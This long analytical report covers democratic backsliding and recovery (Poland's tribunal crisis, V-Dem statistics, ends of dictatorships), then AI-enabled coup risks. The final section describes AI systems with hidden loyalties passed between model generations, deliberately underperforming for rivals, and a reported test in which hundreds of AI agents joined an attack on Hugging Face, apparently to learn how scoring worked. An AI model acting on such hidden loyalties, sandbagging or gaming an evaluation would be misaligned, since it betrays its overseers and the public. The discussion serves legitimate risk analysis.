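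Poland came close to proving them right. If Nawrocki had treated the oath as a formality, the new judges would have been in the majority by late September 2026. After the ruling of 12 May, however, waiting meant accepting that the president could keep new judges out indefinitely. The dates on which the old judges took office, as given by Infor.pl, make it possible to calculate how long that would have taken:

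| End of nine-year term | Judge leaving | Pre-2023 judges left |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Wyrembak | 6 |
| May 2028 | Sych | 5 |
| December 2028 | Piotrowicz and Stelina | 3 |
| January 2029 | Wojciechowski | 2 |
| April 2029 | Sochański | 1 |
| February 2031 | Święczkowski | 0 |

Waiting for holdovers from the previous government to leave works only if they also follow the rules. If Nawrocki had sworn in nobody else, the three new judges he had accepted would not have outnumbered the old ones until January 2029. The next parliamentary election is due in autumn 2027, so PiS could have returned to power first and filled the empty seats itself.

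Still, Poland is a poor test of obeying a captured court, because Tusk's government never really tried it. The government refused to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings and left seats on it empty, so it lost the authority that comes from obeying the court and got no closer to controlling it.

Scheppele, Pech and Kisilowski (2026), in *Whose Coup?*, defend the takeover as a necessary step towards restoring the rule of law. In their view, Święczkowski and his deputy had usurped the leadership of an unlawfully composed Tribunal, so suspending them did not overthrow a legitimate authority. Much of the support for this position comes from the European courts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in late 2025 that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. According to Biernat, in *Doniosłe wyroki Trybunału Sprawiedliwości w sprawach polskich z końca 2025*, this was the first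 time it had found a country in breach of EU law because of irregularities at a constitutional court. Poland is also bound by the European courts, so its government could not obey the Tribunal on the excluded judges without disobeying the European Court of Human Rights.

Święczkowski's immunity was a further obstacle, because a prosecutor can charge a constitutional judge only with the consent of the Tribunal, which he ran. The quorum rule also helped the old judges. An assembly needs ten of the 15 judges, so any six could block it by staying away, and seven old judges remained.

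Korwin-Piotrowska relied on a rule written for ordinary courts. Some objections come from people with no sympathy for PiS. Marcin Matczak, a liberal law professor who considers Święczkowski the worst possible head of the Tribunal, says the legal basis for removing him "is nonexistent for a million reasons", Continental Wire reports. Poland's Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, also said the suspensions raised serious legal objections, according to 444's *Lengyel válság* (2026).

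The case for seating the excluded judges is strong, because the Sejm had elected them to vacant seats and outside bodies had confirmed their right to work. Suspending Święczkowski had a weaker legal basis, though it is difficult to see how else the judges could have started work while he controlled the building. Treating eight judges as meeting a quorum of ten is harder to defend, because any future group that is two judges short could do the same.

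Removing Jarosław Wyrembak, the duplicate judge who had dissented in May, looks worst of all. Rzeczpospolita's *Z listy sędziów TK zniknęło jedno nazwisko* (2026) reports that the new leadership dropped him from the Tribunal's list in November and that constitutional lawyers disagree about whether his mandate had expired. By the old count his term would have ended in January anyway, so the new leadership took on another legal dispute to gain about two months.

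Overriding the old leadership gave the Tribunal new management and a plan for its backlog within five weeks. But the president still doesn't recognise the judges in charge, and losing parties can challenge their rulings by arguing that the wrong people sat, the same objection Tusk's government made to the old Tribunal. The new judges could answer part of this criticism by ruling against the government when the law requires it.

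Hungary's government avoided the dilemma because it had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. In Poland, changing the constitution would require an agreement between the government and the opposition. Deputy Prime Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, who leads a smaller party in Tusk's coalition, and leaders of the opposition Confederation party have called for a "restart" of the Tribunal. Ending the current judges' terms early would probably require a constitutional amendment. Tusk ruled out a compromise on 31 October, although he offered Nawrocki a private meeting a few days later. Mateusz Morawiecki, a former PiS prime minister, said the restart could come only after Tusk's government had been replaced.

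## How often entrenched rule has been reversed, and by what

*Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, lists Poland among ten countries that were reversing an earlier decline in democracy in 2025, despite the fight over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. V-Dem calls such a reversal a *U-turn*, and its researchers have counted U-turns going back to 1900. Their counts are the broadest evidence on how often countries reverse autocratization, though they cover only reversals that come quickly.

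### How V-Dem counts U-turns

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines country experts' ratings of elections, press freedom and the freedom to form parties and associations into a score from 0 to 1. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) say an episode of autocratization begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but they count it only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a year, recovers by 0.10 over five years, or stays flat for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the end of the decline, they treat the decline and the rise as one turnaround.

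If a country falls from 0.60 to 0.42 in three years, stays there for two and then climbs to 0.55, V-Dem counts the earlier level as restored because the final score is within 0.10 of the starting score. A final score above 0.70 would count as an improvement, and one below 0.50 as a partial recovery.

The published version of the study (2025) counts 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023. Nord's presentation of the results gives a total of 198 episodes of autocratization, so 52% became U-turns. Over the last 30 years the share was 73%. In 90% of U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. In the 2024 version, the average U-turn took nine years: 2.9 of decline, 2.4 at the bottom and 3.7 of recovery. The time at the bottom and the recovery together lasted about twice as long as the decline.

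Nord and colleagues admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary. They chose it because most countries hold an election within that time. Argentina's juntas of 1966 and 1976 each ruled for about seven years, but only the first counts towards a U-turn, because the gap between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery was five years after 1966 and six after 1976. The first recovery ended in another coup after three years. The recovery of 1983 has lasted ever since, although the limit excludes it.

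The Gambia was one of Africa's few long-standing democracies until Yahya Jammeh's coup in 1994. The 2024 study counts the election he staged in 1996 as part of a turnaround, though only a partial one. But his removal in January 2017, after 22 years in power, falls outside the U-turn count because the original decline had ended long before.

Countries outside the 52% may therefore still have recovered. Nord and colleagues give Pinochet's Chile as an example of a durable autocracy, but Chile became a democracy again in 1990.

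### What happens to democracies

More than half of the turnarounds in the 2024 study began in countries that were already autocracies. A January 2025 V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg covers only the 99 episodes since 1900 that began in democracies. In roughly 80% of them democracy broke down, meaning the country became an autocracy, with or without elections. Democracy recovered soon afterwards in about half of the countries where it broke down.

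The figures since 1994 are similar. Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes whose outcome is known, or 84%, and 54% of those breakdowns ended in a U-turn. At these rates, of 100 democracies that start to decline, about 16 would avoid breakdown, 45 would break down and recover, and 39 would remain autocracies.

Democracies seem much more likely to recover if the decline stops early. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped after about four years and began to reverse after about six. According to the brief, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after more than a decade of decline, except possibly Bolivia. Nord and Lindberg conclude that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years.

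That conclusion is too strong. The pattern applies to long declines, not long dictatorships, and Chile and the Gambia both recovered after more than a decade of autocracy. The pattern may also reflect which countries remain in the sample. Countries with strong courts and united oppositions tend to recover early, so those still declining after ten years probably had weaker courts and more divided oppositions from the start.

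Hungary will be a clear exception to the rule if its V-Dem scores return to near their old level now that Orbán has lost power. V-Dem dates the country's decline from the end of 2009, sixteen years before his defeat, and has classed it as an autocracy with elections since 2018. By 2025 it had fallen further than any other country in V-Dem's main group of current decliners.

### Episodes still under way

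The 2024 study left out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. If all of them counted as unreversed, the share of declines since 1900 that were reversed would fall from 48% to 40%.

The uncertainty is much greater for recent decades. The study found 32 turnarounds among 46 finished episodes since the mid-1990s, or 70%. Assuming the 40 unfinished episodes belong to the same period, the eventual share could range from 37%, if none of them turns around, to 84%, if all do.

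Leaving out open episodes also biases the 73% upward, so it is probably too high as a forecast for today's declines. An episode that ends in a quick recovery enters the count early, while a decline that continues is left out. India had been in decline since 2008 and Hungary since 2009, yet neither counted as an unreversed case in the 2025 data. V-Dem found 44 countries in decline in 2025 and only ten U-turns under way.

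A fall in the number of declining countries can mislead in the same way, because some declines end when the ruler has finished entrenching himself. V-Dem gives Russia and Türkiye as examples.

### Recoveries that do not last

Bianchi and colleagues object that U-turns are poor evidence of resilience. Of the 68 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022 that returned a country to roughly its earlier level, 36 began and ended below 0.5 on the index, their threshold for democracy. Nord and colleagues classify democracies differently, but 48 of their 98 turnarounds also ended in autocracies.

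A recorded recovery can mean little. In Tunisia, President Kais Saied carried out a self-coup in 2021 and later brought back elections, which raised the country's score enough to count as a U-turn. V-Dem calls the U-turn "technical" because Saied's government designed the elections to legitimise his rule and most parties boycotted them.

Bianchi and colleagues then checked whether each country that returned to democracy held its new level for five years, allowing for a fall of up to 0.05. Before 1994, 81.8% of the countries passed. Since then only Mali and Malawi have passed, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

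The numbers in their accepted manuscript are slightly inconsistent. It gives 19 U-turns back to democracy before 1994 and 21 after. Two out of 21 is 9.5%, not the stated 10.5%, which would fit two out of 19. No whole number out of 19 gives the stated 81.8%. Five of the later U-turns were also completed in 2022, the last year of the data, so nobody could yet say whether they would last. Without those five, 14 of 16 failed, or 88%. The claim that nearly 90% failed still holds after these corrections, but it rests on very few countries.

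The test is also strict. A country that climbs to 0.70 and then slips to 0.64 fails it, although it may still hold free elections. V-Dem also counts a fall of 0.03 as one of the events that end a recovery, so the recorded end is often a peak, and some decline afterwards is likely. But neither problem explains why the pass rate dropped so far, because the same test and rules applied before 1994.

The holdovers described in the previous section partly explain this. New governments also inherit enlarged powers and find them useful. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor jailed him on a treason charge. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, but later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime. V-Dem reports that Zambia is turning back into an autocracy, though it still technically counts as a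 U-turn. Bianchi and colleagues add that Western governments now spend less on supporting democracy abroad and put less pressure on rulers who undermine it.

Both sets of findings can be true because Nord and colleagues examine whether a country gets back to its earlier level, while Bianchi and colleagues examine whether it stays there. If a country takes six years to recover from each seizure of power and then keeps its recovery for six years before the next one, every seizure is reversed, but its people still live under rulers they cannot vote out half the time.

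This suggests that the damage can often be repaired, but that repair gives little protection against another attack. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that each episode also makes the next recovery less likely, though they do not measure this.

### The dispute over resilience

The argument about U-turns is part of an older one about why democracies survive. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) traces that older argument back at least to Seymour Martin Lipset, who linked democracy's survival to national wealth in 1960. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi made the claim more precise by reporting that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, the year before its coup.

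Levitsky and Way, the political scientists who coined "competitive authoritarianism", argued in 2015 that fears of a democratic recession were exaggerated. Average scores on four leading democracy indices had stayed level or risen between 2000 and 2013. They thought observers had expected too much after the Cold War and were now too gloomy because those expectations had failed.

In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) are also optimistic, arguing that democracies erode far more often than they collapse and that wealth and long experience of democracy protect them. Bermeo (2022) replied by asking how recent changes in capitalism and party competition affect that protection. She thought the most important question was why democracy's defenders succeed or fail, which a country's income alone cannot explain.

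The study of democracies since 1900 cited in the first section helps narrow the disagreement, because it linked wealth only to the chance that a decline would begin. Rich countries may therefore suffer fewer political attacks without being any better at surviving them.

Much of the dispute depends on where researchers draw the line between a damaged democracy and an autocracy. If V-Dem is right to class Hungary as an autocracy from 2018, then democracy broke down in a fairly rich member of the European Union. Someone who defines democracy by whether the government can lose an election could answer that democracy never broke down, because Orbán did lose. His defeat therefore counts as either the reversal of an autocracy or the survival of a democracy, depending on the definition.

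Andrew Little and Anne Meng took this objection further in 2024. They argued that observable measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, and that experts might simply have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for such a bias and found little sign of it. Turnover figures can also mislead, because a ruler can capture the courts and the press years before an election shows whether he can still lose.

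### How long autocracies last

Figures on U-turns leave out the dictatorships that last for decades. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes in power between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from, so one regime can outlast several dictators. About half of the regime changes they recorded replaced one autocracy with another.

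How long a regime lasts depends heavily on who runs it. In one dataset, dominant-party regimes lasted about 26 years on average, personalist regimes about 11 and military regimes about 7. If each type fell at a steady rate, about 4% of dominant-party regimes, 9% of personalist regimes and 14% of military regimes would fall each year.

Those rates include takeovers by new dictators. If half of the falls in each group led to democracy, the yearly chances of a transition to democracy would be about 2%, 4.5% and 7%. At the rough 2% rate, a party regime has a better than one-in-three chance of going fifty years without giving way to a democracy. The real gap between party and military regimes is probably wider, because officers are readier to negotiate a handover when they can return to their barracks and keep their careers.

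Svolik's count of the dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 shows who does the removing:

| How the dictator lost office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are by far the greatest danger to a dictator, but they usually want to replace him. Even since 1990, coups against dictators have produced more new dictatorships than democracies, so the methods that remove the most rulers may not restore the most democracies.

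### Lost elections

An election has an advantage over every other remedy because it removes the ruler and supplies a lawful successor on the same day. Rulers who hold unfair elections risk losing power, but most keep it for a long time. Of the 35 competitive authoritarian regimes that Levitsky and Way followed from the early 1990s, fewer than half had become democracies by 2008. Malaysia's ruling coalition governed for more than sixty years before it lost an election in 2018.

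Rulers often bring these defeats on themselves. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman reviewed every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that in about two-thirds of them, rulers who were trying to keep power lost it through their own mistakes. Some called a vote they expected to win, as Pinochet did with his 1988 plebiscite. Others ignored unrest until it was too late, or began limited reforms that they could not stop.

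Opponents must still be able to exploit the mistake. According to V-Dem, clean elections or an independent election commission helped in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Broad opposition coalitions also helped, and there is some evidence that they work best when parties form them early. A divided opposition can waste a majority of the vote, as Hungary's did in 2014.

V-Dem's brief is more sceptical about parliaments, which it says can do very little once a decline has started. South Korea's National Assembly stopped President Yoon in 2024, but he attacked it openly in one night. A president who takes over a state gradually normally has a majority in parliament. The brief also warns that opponents who try to remove an elected ruler by irregular means usually make a breakdown more likely. A failed attempt gives the ruler a reason to purge the state, as President Erdoğan did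 after part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow him in 2016.

### Mass protest

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They report that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones, and attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants. More people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and a large crowd is more likely to include relatives of the soldiers the ruler sends against it.

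They explain protest partly as a way to trigger other remedies. It makes obeying the ruler harder until soldiers, officials or business owners stop doing so, as Romania's army did in 1989. Crowds rarely capture a palace by force themselves.

The comparison may make peaceful protest look more effective than it is, for two reasons. Opponents choose their own methods, and they may protest peacefully where the ruler already looks weak and take up arms where he has crushed every protest. The list also covers only campaigns that grew large enough to notice, so it leaves out protests that police stopped on the first day.

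Protest has become less successful since the 1990s. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in that decade and fell below 34% after 2010, when only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded. The average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to this lower turnout, and also to a reliance on street marches over strikes and to governments that have learned to infiltrate movements and monitor their organisers online.

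Overthrowing a ruler also does not guarantee democracy. Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, and less than 6% after a successful violent one. Multiplying the 57% by the success rate since 2010 suggests that about one in five nonviolent campaigns now leads to democracy. This figure is rough because the 57% comes from the earlier period and some campaigns sought independence rather than a change of government.

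### Splits at the top and the death of the ruler

Members of the ruling group can turn against a leader without staging a coup. Péter Magyar left Fidesz and beat it at the polls, and Maithripala Sirisena had been a minister under the Sri Lankan president he defeated. Mahathir Mohamad, who led Malaysia's opposition to victory in 2018, had been prime minister for 22 years. Defectors know how the regime works and can reassure its voters and officials that they have little to fear from a change. They may also keep some of the regime's habits, as Sirisena did.

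A ruler's death in office seldom ends the regime. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92% of cases.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by the interests of the people around the ruler, who all stand to lose their positions, and perhaps their freedom, if they fight over the succession and let outsiders take power. A dictator who dies of natural causes has also usually ruled for a long time and already dealt with his most dangerous rivals. Nicolás Maduro succeeded Hugo Chávez in Venezuela in 2013, and Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in North Korea in 2011.

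A dictator's death has occasionally led to the end of his regime. Spain began its return to democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, because the king he had chosen as his successor used his powers to dismantle the dictatorship. In Guinea, officers seized power within hours of President Lansana Conté's death in 2008, which ended his regime but did not give citizens control of the next one.

In the first section's model, the ruler's death is one of the things that keep the reversal rate above zero, but its contribution must be small. If a ruler has a 3% chance of dying in a given year, and his death has an 8% chance of bringing down the regime, then the regime has about a 0.24% chance of ending this way each year, or about once every 400 years on average.

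### Foreign force and the Gambia

Foreign armies restored several European democracies in 1944 and 1945, and V-Dem counts some of these liberations as U-turns. These liberations are a poor guide to other interventions. The Netherlands and Denmark had governed themselves democratically until Germany invaded, and most of their citizens wanted the old institutions back. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in 2013 that foreign-imposed regime change has not, on average, made countries more democratic. Results were better in countries that were already fairly rich or had been democracies before.

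The Gambia in 2017 is the best recent case of foreign states enforcing an election. On 1 December 2016, President Jammeh won about 40% of the vote and lost to Adama Barrow, a property developer backed by most of the opposition, who won about 43%. Jammeh conceded on television the next day. A week later he demanded a new election, shortly after a member of Barrow's coalition said publicly that the new government would prosecute Jammeh.

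Jammeh then asked the Supreme Court to annul the result, but the court didn't have enough judges to hear the case. He had dismissed several and relied on judges borrowed from other countries, who would not be available for months. By weakening the court, he had deprived himself of a legal excuse to stay. Parliament, where his party had a large majority, declared a state of emergency and extended his term by 90 days.

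The regional bloc, ECOWAS, had meanwhile sent presidents to negotiate with Jammeh and prepared a force led by Senegal, which surrounds the Gambia except at the coast. Barrow took the oath on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in Senegal's capital. The United Nations Security Council supported him the same day, and ECOWAS troops crossed the border. The head of the Gambian army said his soldiers would not fight. After a final round of talks, Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January, seven weeks after the election.

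Foreign force worked there alongside an election with a clear winner and an army that refused to resist. The intervening states were also much stronger than their small neighbour and agreed on what they wanted. ECOWAS threatened to use force in Niger after the 2023 coup but did not invade. Niger was far larger, and its junta had allies in neighbouring countries. The American capture of Maduro did not put the winner of Venezuela's disputed election in office.

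The Gambian recovery has lasted better than most. V-Dem measured a larger gain there than in any other country it listed as democratising in 2025. It also noted concerns in 2023 and 2024 about the harassment of journalists and opponents.

### What reversal does not restore

A country's democracy score can return to its old level while many of its people never recover what they lost. The Gambia's truth commission concluded in 2021 that Jammeh's state and its agents had killed between 240 and 250 people. Another inquiry found that he had stolen at least $360 million, in one of the world's poorest countries. Selling the property he left behind could recover only part of the money.

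In Chile, the dictatorship killed or disappeared more than 3,000 people. The authorities hid or never returned the bodies of 1,469 people. Investigators had identified the remains of only 307 of them when the government began a new search in 2023, fifty years after the coup. Around 200,000 Chileans went into exile. Many came home after 1990, but by then others had jobs abroad and children who had grown up speaking another language.

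Lost time is harder to compensate for than lost property. A Chilean who turned 18 just after the parliamentary election of March 1973 had to wait until she was 34 to vote in a free one. A later government could restore her right to vote, but it could not give her a say in the decisions that others had already made about schools, wages and pensions.

Argentina's last junta took babies from women it held in secret prisons and gave them to other families, many connected to the regime. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, an organisation of relatives, estimates that there were about 500 such children. By July 2025 it had found 140, using genetic tests that did not exist when the junta took power. Those still missing are now in their forties, and most probably do not know that anyone is looking for them.

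## How AI could help a small group seize power

Yahya Jammeh left the Gambia in 2017 after the head of his army said that the soldiers would not fight. In Seoul in 2024, special forces entered the National Assembly but did not drag out the lawmakers voting to end martial law. Both presidents formally commanded their troops but could not make them act. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could free a leader from needing soldiers to cooperate. A small group, or even one person, could use AI for the work that plotters have always had to persuade other people to do.

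Even dictators need soldiers to supply force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate, and leaders hold back from some orders for fear that they will. Davidson and colleagues think that AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies. Conventional coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but machines that obey one person would not have that loyalty.

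### How much AI the argument assumes

The argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. It also depends on how many copies one organisation could run.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, and an average American works about 1,800, so the copies could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. By comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

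Across that range, the company would command between a quarter and 2,500 times as much labour as the world's researchers supply. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, partly because AI research would probably make the systems more efficient. But the estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so it is not enough by itself to establish that one company could outwork everyone else.

### Three risk factors

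An AI workforce has *singular loyalty* if it obeys one leader even when the leader's orders break the law. Developers are unlikely to build such systems by default, since armies and governments will face pressure to buy AI that follows the law. But a president who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask that military AI obey the president, and few people may examine the details in a war or emergency.

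It is also hard to specify what a law-abiding system should do when the authorities disagree about the law. In Warsaw in October 2026, two groups of judges each claimed to be the lawful leadership of the Constitutional Tribunal. A security system instructed to obey the law would have had to decide which group to let into the building.

An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve the organisation that runs it but works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, an executive could have one generation of systems hide a loyalty in the next. That generation could pass it on to later ones, eventually including systems used by the government or the army. Military inspectors would test a product years after the people who might have noticed the original tampering had left the process.

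*Exclusive access* means a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading companies, and a government may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. A small lead could also grow quickly once AI can do AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much AI progress as the previous three years did.

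Access to the strongest AI systems could also narrow inside a company. Developers restrict dangerous capabilities to protect the public, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Precautions against misuse by outsiders could therefore leave these systems with the people best placed to seize power.

A few companies already dominate AI hardware. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The capacity figure somewhat overstates the concentration, because these three companies rent capacity to others, including rival developers. Davidson and colleagues also note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year,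 so poorer groups can often match a leading system a year or two later. That delay would be harmless if progress were slow, but not if AI made years' worth of progress in a few months.

Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. An executive with exclusive access could hide a loyalty that auditors with weaker tools would miss. Openly loyal systems could do that work in place of employees who might report it. Secretly loyal systems could perform badly for everyone except their real master, or give rivals bad advice, which would widen the gap in access further. An assessment that treats the three risks as independent would therefore probably underestimate the danger.

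### Paths through the army and through elected office

Davidson and colleagues describe four military paths to seizing power. Three require armed forces that have already deployed many autonomous weapons. The weapons' command structure might give one person's orders too much weight, the weapons might be secretly loyal to a small group, or someone with superior hacking ability might take control of some and disable others. In the fourth, a group with exclusive access to advanced AI builds its own force. Building a private army has always required too many workers to keep it secret, but automated factories might make secrecy possible.

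The plotters would not need to control the whole army. About 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Davidson and colleagues also cite the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, but French troops restored him within days. Small forces win when larger ones stay out, usually because other commanders think the plotters have already won. Plotters with a few hundred machines would still have to convince human officers that the coup had succeeded, or be able to defeat them.

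AI might help plotters create a shared belief among officers that a coup will succeed. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could influence what every commander expected the others to do. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters controlled television but still failed to convince the army that they had won.

An elected head of government could use AI to seize power without weapons, by finding legal loopholes, planning campaigns and choosing which opponents to prosecute under laws that officials had never had the staff to enforce. Replacing officials with AI would remove people who might delay or leak an unlawful order. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than governments that depend on taxing them. A state that relied on taxing a few AI companies might also answer less to its citizens, which could make seizing power easier.

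Viktor Orbán and Nayib Bukele took most of these steps with human lawyers and officials, so AI would speed up a method that already works. It might help most where leaders lack competent staff. It would help less with problems such as the falling living standards that contributed to Orbán's defeat.

On all of these paths, people would still have chances to refuse, but many would come earlier. Replacing soldiers or civil servants takes years of budgets, contracts and tests, and legislators, engineers and procurement officers have to cooperate at every stage. These earlier chances would be harder to recognise, though. A soldier ordered to drag lawmakers out of parliament knows what the order means, but an engineer who gives a president's instructions priority in software may think of it as an ordinary design decision.

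### What exists in late 2026

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI was still too limited to help significantly with a coup. AI has become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack showed that many agents can work together against a real company, but not that they could take over an army's weapons.

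Autonomous armed forces remain much further off. Steckler (2026) points out in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that most drones described as "AI-enabled" still have human pilots, use narrow software, and need crews to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Robots also cannot yet match people at most physical work. The first three military paths are therefore not feasible for now, and the fourth depends on factories that do not exist.

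Secret loyalties exist only in a primitive form. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models, which hide a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception as basic and easy to discover. Much of the argument also depends on fully automated AI research, which does not exist yet. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to begin automating AI research and to bring much faster progress within a year or two. He has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and for the American government, but his forecast is at the early end of expert opinion.

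### An estimate of 23%

Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, also published a set of probabilities in its newsletter in November 2026. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

The figure applies only if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that both conditions hold would put the risk from these routes at about 11 or 12%. The ranges around the estimate are wide, and nonplus acknowledges that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

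By nonplus's estimates, national leaders are involved in most of the danger. Two routes contribute more than any others: an autocratic state could pull ahead of its democratic rivals in developing AI, or the elected leader of a democracy could team up with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and stop it.

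The 23% therefore doesn't estimate the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup, because an autocrat who wins the race in AI may have ruled at home for decades and have no need to overthrow anyone. The ranking of routes is probably more useful than the total, and history gives it some support. The self-coup leaders on Zhu's list succeeded more often than coup plotters have, which suggests that already holding office is a large advantage.

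### Can AI win arguments with voters?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

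The human persuaders had strong incentives. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in people's views compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
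| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average. As coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

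AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. It answered within a second, in messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its conversations contained about 12 factual claims, down from about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

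In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers questioned many of the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among them, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign cannot count on many voters giving a chatbot 14 minutes of attention.

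### From persuasion to results

These experiments measured opinions on policies, but others have measured opinions of candidates. In one that Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters. However, voters may say they like a candidate better without changing their vote.

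As a rough calculation, suppose a party held one such conversation with a tenth of all voters, and 2% of those people switched to it from its main rival. The party would gain 0.2% of the vote and its rival would lose as much, so the gap between them would change by 0.4 points. That could decide a very close election, but it would not have prevented Orbán's defeat. Repeating the conversations every week until polling day might have a larger effect, because people would have less time to switch back, but nobody has yet tested this at scale.

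A campaign can also use AI to make an opinion look more popular than it is. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned of "swarms" of AI personas working towards the same goal. Each persona would keep a consistent identity and memory, join real online communities and adjust its messages to the replies it received. One operator could then make thousands of accounts look like independent citizens who agreed with each other.

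Voters, protesters and officers all base their choices partly on what they think others will do, so a swarm that fakes a majority can discourage the real one even if its arguments persuade no one. Full-scale swarms remain theoretical, though some of the parts exist. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way conversations. But platforms can look for large numbers of coordinated accounts, and an operator would have to keep them hidden throughout a campaign.

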